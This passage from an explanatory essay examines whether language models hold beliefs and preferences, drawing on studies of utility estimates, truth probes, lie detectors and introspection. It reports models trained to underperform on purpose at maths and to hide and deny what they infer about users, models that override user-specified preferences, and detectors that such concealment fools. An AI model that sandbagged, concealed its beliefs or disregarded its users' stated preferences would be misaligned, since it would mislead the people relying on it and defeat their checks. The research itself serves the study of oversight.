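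The most widely noticed results in *Utility Engineering* are also the most sensitive to small errors. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between the two b's. Suppose d is 0.23. If a is 0.1, the result is about 10, but if a is 0.2, it is only about 3. A modest change in the choices could therefore produce a large change in the exchange rate. The direction of the bias would be harder to explain away if it kept appearing under different wordings.

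The researchers add that, if asked outright, GPT-4o may deny that it values people from one country more than people from another. They take the pattern in its choices to reveal what it really values. But an interpretationist has to make sense of everything GPT-4o does, including its denials. It looks rather like Schwitzgebel's professor Juliet, whose reactions to her students don't match what she sincerely says, and it may likewise be in between having this preference and not having it.

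Showing that a model's choices are coherent does not show that they do more than reflect biases in its training data, because biases can be consistent with each other. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a later study that uses the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, therefore goes too far in treating their work as a fundamental challenge to the assumption that models merely reflect such biases. Mazeika and colleagues themselves found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suggested that this is because the models learned from much the same text. This doesn't show that the models have no preferences, since people also get many of theirs from those around them.

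Choices that a model keeps making against instructions would be harder to dismiss as an echo. Sun and colleagues report that Yamin and others, in a second paper from 2026, looked for the preferences that best explain a model's stated beliefs and its decisions together. They found that models tend to return to their own preferences instead of adopting those a user specifies. Suppose a doctor tells a model that a missed diagnosis is only twice as bad as a false alarm, but it keeps recommending tests as if a missed diagnosis were ten times as bad. She could predict its recommendations better by supposing that it prefers to be cautious than by rereading her instructions. But the model might recommend the same tests because it misunderstood her or couldn't do the arithmetic. To rule that out, she would need to check whether it got the sums right when she asked for nothing else.

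## What looking inside an AI system can add

If a doctor can't tell why a language model keeps recommending too many tests, researchers may be able to find out by looking inside it, which they couldn't do with a colleague. A language model is a very long calculation, and anyone who has its weights can record every number in the calculation, change one and run it again. If part of that calculation amounts to a belief that the patient is ill, or to a preference for caution, researchers might find it.

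How much researchers need to find inside a model depends on what beliefs are. Representationalists such as Fodor need this evidence most, because on their view sensible behaviour isn't enough if nothing inside the model has the right content. Interpretationists mostly don't need it. If Smolin and Wilder can predict a model's bets from a single number, it doesn't matter to an interpretationist whether that number appears in the model's calculation. Others hold that Block's conversation machine has no beliefs because it only looks up its replies. They need to rule out that the model does the same, but they don't need to find a separate state for each belief.

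Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that something could have beliefs without any inner representation of truth. They recommend looking inside language models mainly because the behavioural evidence was limited. The models only produced text, and nobody could pay them for accurate forecasts. That reason is weaker now that people give models tools and long tasks. The gaming problem remains, though, because models learn to write from people.

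### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to read one kind of information from the numbers inside a model. When a model processes a sentence, it turns each word into a list of thousands of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The list for a word can take in information from earlier words but not from later ones, so only the list for the last word can reflect the whole sentence. To look for a representation of truth, researchers:

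1. collect many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country";
2. give each statement to the model and record the list for the last word at one layer;
3. train the probe to tell from these lists which statements are true;
4. test it on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

The simplest probes work like a single unit in the network that learned sentences about animals. A probe takes as input the numbers recorded from the model, not the statement itself, and researchers read its output as the probability that the statement is true. If the probe does well on new statements, something in the recorded numbers correlates with truth, at least for statements of that kind.

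Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell got impressive results from this method in 2023, using somewhat more complicated probes and 6,084 statements about six subjects. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model, and the probes at its last layer correctly classified 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts. But when the statements were negated, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. New probes trained on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies still classified only 53 per cent of the negated scientific statements correctly. Perhaps the first probes had detected little more than whether the words in a sentence belong together.

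In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues had tried not telling the probe which statements were true. They gave it pairs of opposite statements and trained it to keep this quantity small:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The probe gives a statement the probability p⁺ and its negation p⁻. The first part of the formula penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises failing to favour one statement over the other. Giving both statements 0.5 results in a penalty of 0.25, while giving them 0.99 and 0.01 results in a penalty of only 0.0001. Burns and his colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent on many sets of questions.

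When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on plain statements and their negations, the probes kept the quantity close to zero but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the last layer, they gave positive statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had learned to detect the word "not". Burns and his colleagues had a method for hiding this cue, but it didn't work here. A better method might work, but a probe that detected what most people believe would also keep the quantity close to zero, since people who believe a statement generally reject its negation.

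### Probes that track obedience

Researchers have since trained probes on negated statements too, and on conversations in which a model lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing a part. They asked three models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This gave them 8,916 answers, half true and half false.

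They scored each probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Most probes did well at first. But every false answer came after an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers then placed the true answers after the same instruction. In another test, the model was told to put its answer to a sum, such as 7 + 6, in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the false one, "[11]", followed it.

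| What researchers trained the probe on | Original answers | Same instruction for both | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These scores are for Llama 3.3 70B. In the brackets test, the first three probes nearly always rated the false answer as truer. They seem to have learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincides with telling the truth because developers train models to be honest.

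The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the brackets test is no surprise. Its score on the characters is more impressive, because none of them appeared in its training. This score suggests that a model playing a flat-earther still carries the information that the earth is round, and so that this information belongs to something more lasting than the character. But the probe may be detecting what scientists accept, which a model needs to represent even if it believes nothing. The researchers expect to find more ways to mislead probes.

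### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an inner state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each standard more or less fully.

- Accuracy: the state should mostly mark true statements as true on matters the model ought to know about. A state that only reflects how long a sentence is would fail.
- Coherence: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a statement shouldn't matter. Whatever Azaria and Mitchell's probes detected fails this standard.
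- Uniformity: the state should mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. A state that works for comparisons between numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write. A state that carries accurate information but has no effect on the output would fail.

The first and third standards are partly there for researchers' convenience. A model trained only on falsehoods might form thoroughly false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that asking whether those beliefs were reasonable would be more appealing philosophically, but they ask for accuracy because it is easier to check. As for the third standard, nobody would conclude that a woman had no beliefs because her brain stored geography and arithmetic in different ways, and a model that did the same would only be harder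 to read.

Use is different because it concerns what the state does. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. When he says a share will rise, she correctly predicts that it will fall. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he tells her, but he doesn't believe them, as the shares he buys show. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate predictions from a model that doesn't make those predictions itself.

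### Changing the state to see what happens

The best way to test whether a model uses an internal state is to alter that state. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining, that they don't want to get wet, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, on the grounds that some protection is better than none, that is evidence that the state was working as a belief. If it recommends the apple or writes nonsense, the researchers have probably just damaged the model.

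This standard does more than the others to separate a belief from a state that merely correlates with truth. Researchers can test accuracy only on statements whose truth they know, and nearly all of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. A state that does well on such a test might track any of these properties, and altering it can help to show which. If the altered model says that most people think Paris is in Spain, but still suggests a train to France for someone who wants to visit Paris, the state represented public opinion.

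Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that they could make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by altering an internal pattern they had linked to truth. The pattern differed between positive and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence that the model does not represent truth uniformly.

The board game Othello offers a cleaner case. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game, used probes to read the position on the board from its activity, and then altered the activity so that it represented a black piece on one square as white. The network then made moves that suited the altered board. Because the game has strict rules, the researchers knew which moves a change of "belief" should produce. We have no such rules for a belief about kidney disease, whose effects depend on what else the model believes and what it is trying to do. Herrmann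 and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceitful one would both use the truth, but in different ways. So even when we look inside a model, we still have to work out its beliefs and preferences together.

In another experiment, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But Chalmers (2025) reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called …" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could easily do so. The edit gave the model part of the profile of a belief, roughly what Schwitzgebel would call an in-between case.

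### Models that have something to hide

Most of this work concerns truth, but researchers would also like to detect goals, especially concealed ones. To test a detector, though, they need models that say one thing and believe another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found little evidence that the models in earlier tests believed something other than what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just produce the words as a reflex. Smith and Chughtai (2025) suggest that, in the worst case, there may be no way to tell which is happening in current models.

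Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models of their own. One deliberately did badly at maths, but only in English. Another assumed every user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Before answering, the models wrote out their reasoning, which included the secret. The researchers tried four detectors: two probes, a method based on how likely the model was to say yes or no to follow-up questions, and a second model that read the reasoning. They scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

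The two probes and the follow-up method typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when the researchers told the original models to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models with secrets. The method that reads the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their secrets. They had little choice, since showing that a model secretly believes something requires some way of detecting the belief. They conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, though a weak detector may still be useful alongside other evidence.

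An interpretationist might instead emphasize behavior. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model with the secret about its users wrote "je suis allée", the form for a female speaker. The extra "e" was better evidence of what it took the user's gender to be than anything most of the detectors found inside it.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to aim for more than yes-or-no verdicts on single statements. He proposes "propositional interpretability", which means explaining what goes on inside an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Researchers often look for concepts, but a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active may be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very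 different from having that as a goal.

The ideal would be what he calls a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes were the reasons for others. With such a log, the doctor could see whether her model wanted to be cautious or had misread her instructions.

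Chalmers expects this to take decades, and he describes several obstacles:

- Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, so they find only what they thought to look for. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress by using one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which goes with which, and could then read off that Greg lives in Italy without having a probe for that proposition.
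- A system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so a log has to be selective.
- Existing methods mostly look for beliefs or knowledge, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals.
- Nobody has a complete theory of what gives an inner state its content. Some theories appeal to the information it carries, which is what a probe measures, and others to what it makes the system do, which researchers test by altering it. Most philosophers think neither is enough alone.

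The last obstacle is the most serious, because without such a theory nobody could tell whether a log was correct. Chalmers hopes AI systems will help philosophers develop one, since researchers can observe and alter these systems far more freely than brains.

### Asking the model

People usually know their own beliefs and preferences without studying their behaviour. Franz, for example, knows that he wants coffee without having to watch himself walk to Starbucks. If language models had the same kind of self-knowledge, we could ask them what they believe and prefer.

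People have limited self-knowledge, particularly about why they prefer something. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

You may not need to look inward to know what you believe. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about your mind. A language model can answer in the same way. If it says it believes Paris is the capital of France, it may only have worked out what the capital of France is, and the report can still be correct. The AI company Anthropic found that asking models whether their own statements were true caught lies surprisingly well, including lies the models had been trained to tell. This method scored 0.82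 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the best method the company tried scored 0.88.

This method doesn't work for preferences, because thinking about coffee as a drink won't tell Franz whether he wants any. An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues is more relevant. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, and the models could then report the weights accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their internal processes at the time. Such recall may be good enough for finding out a model's preferences, since Franz can also say that he prefers coffee to tea without observing anything.

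*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice changes to their internal states. Experimenters told a model that they might inject a "thought" into it. In some trials they added a pattern to its internal activity that corresponded to a concept, such as writing in capitals, and in others they added nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it detected an injected thought and named the right concept, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed. Other models did this less often.

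*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that when concepts were injected into the model Qwen-32B, it almost always denied that anything had happened, reporting only 0.3 per cent of injections. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported 39.9 per cent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It was also better than chance, though far from perfect, at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected. Its internal activity contained signs of an injection even when it denied one, so its denials were poor evidence that it had nothing to report.

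Singh and colleagues suspected that models in such experiments notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed to detect injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even with the option of saying that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't tell the two cases apart. Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept, which is hard to reconcile with Pearson-Vogel's result about the nine concepts.

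In an experiment on beliefs, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models text that contradicted what they had learned in training, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly each answer registered inside the model. The models then had to predict which of three groups the measurement fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time about the answer it had learned. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the model's initial numbers for the two names, "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50 per cent of the time. So the model could have done as well without using any information about its own state. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a pattern for the false answer, and the model's predictions shifted in its favour. But if the model was working out its prediction from the names, interfering with one of them would have had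 the same effect.

Singh and colleagues claim only that nobody has shown that models can introspect in a demanding sense, which requires a model to represent its own states and not just react to them. The doctor doesn't need that kind of introspection. A model that reported its own uncertainty as reliably as a smoke alarm detects smoke would help her, even if, like the alarm, it didn't represent what it was doing. The experiments mostly show that present models are not reliable enough.

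### What a perfect score would leave open

Suppose researchers find a state in the doctor's model that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. It marks truths as true on every subject, whatever their wording, and when the researchers alter it, the model's advice changes just as a doctor's would if she changed her mind. This would be far more than anyone found in the 1990 network of animal sentences, and much of what Fodor asked for.

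Schwitzgebel would agree that the model believes* that the patient is ill, but not that it believes this in his full sense, since these experiments don't show whether a negative test would surprise it. Someone who thinks only living things have beliefs would say the researchers had found an excellent imitation of a belief. An interpretationist who could already predict the model's advice would have credited it with the belief before the experiments began. All three could accept every measurement. Herrmann and Levinstein say only that treating such a state as a belief would be useful, because it would help people predict the model and check its honesty. The doctor could use it for both purposes without knowing which of the other three views was right.
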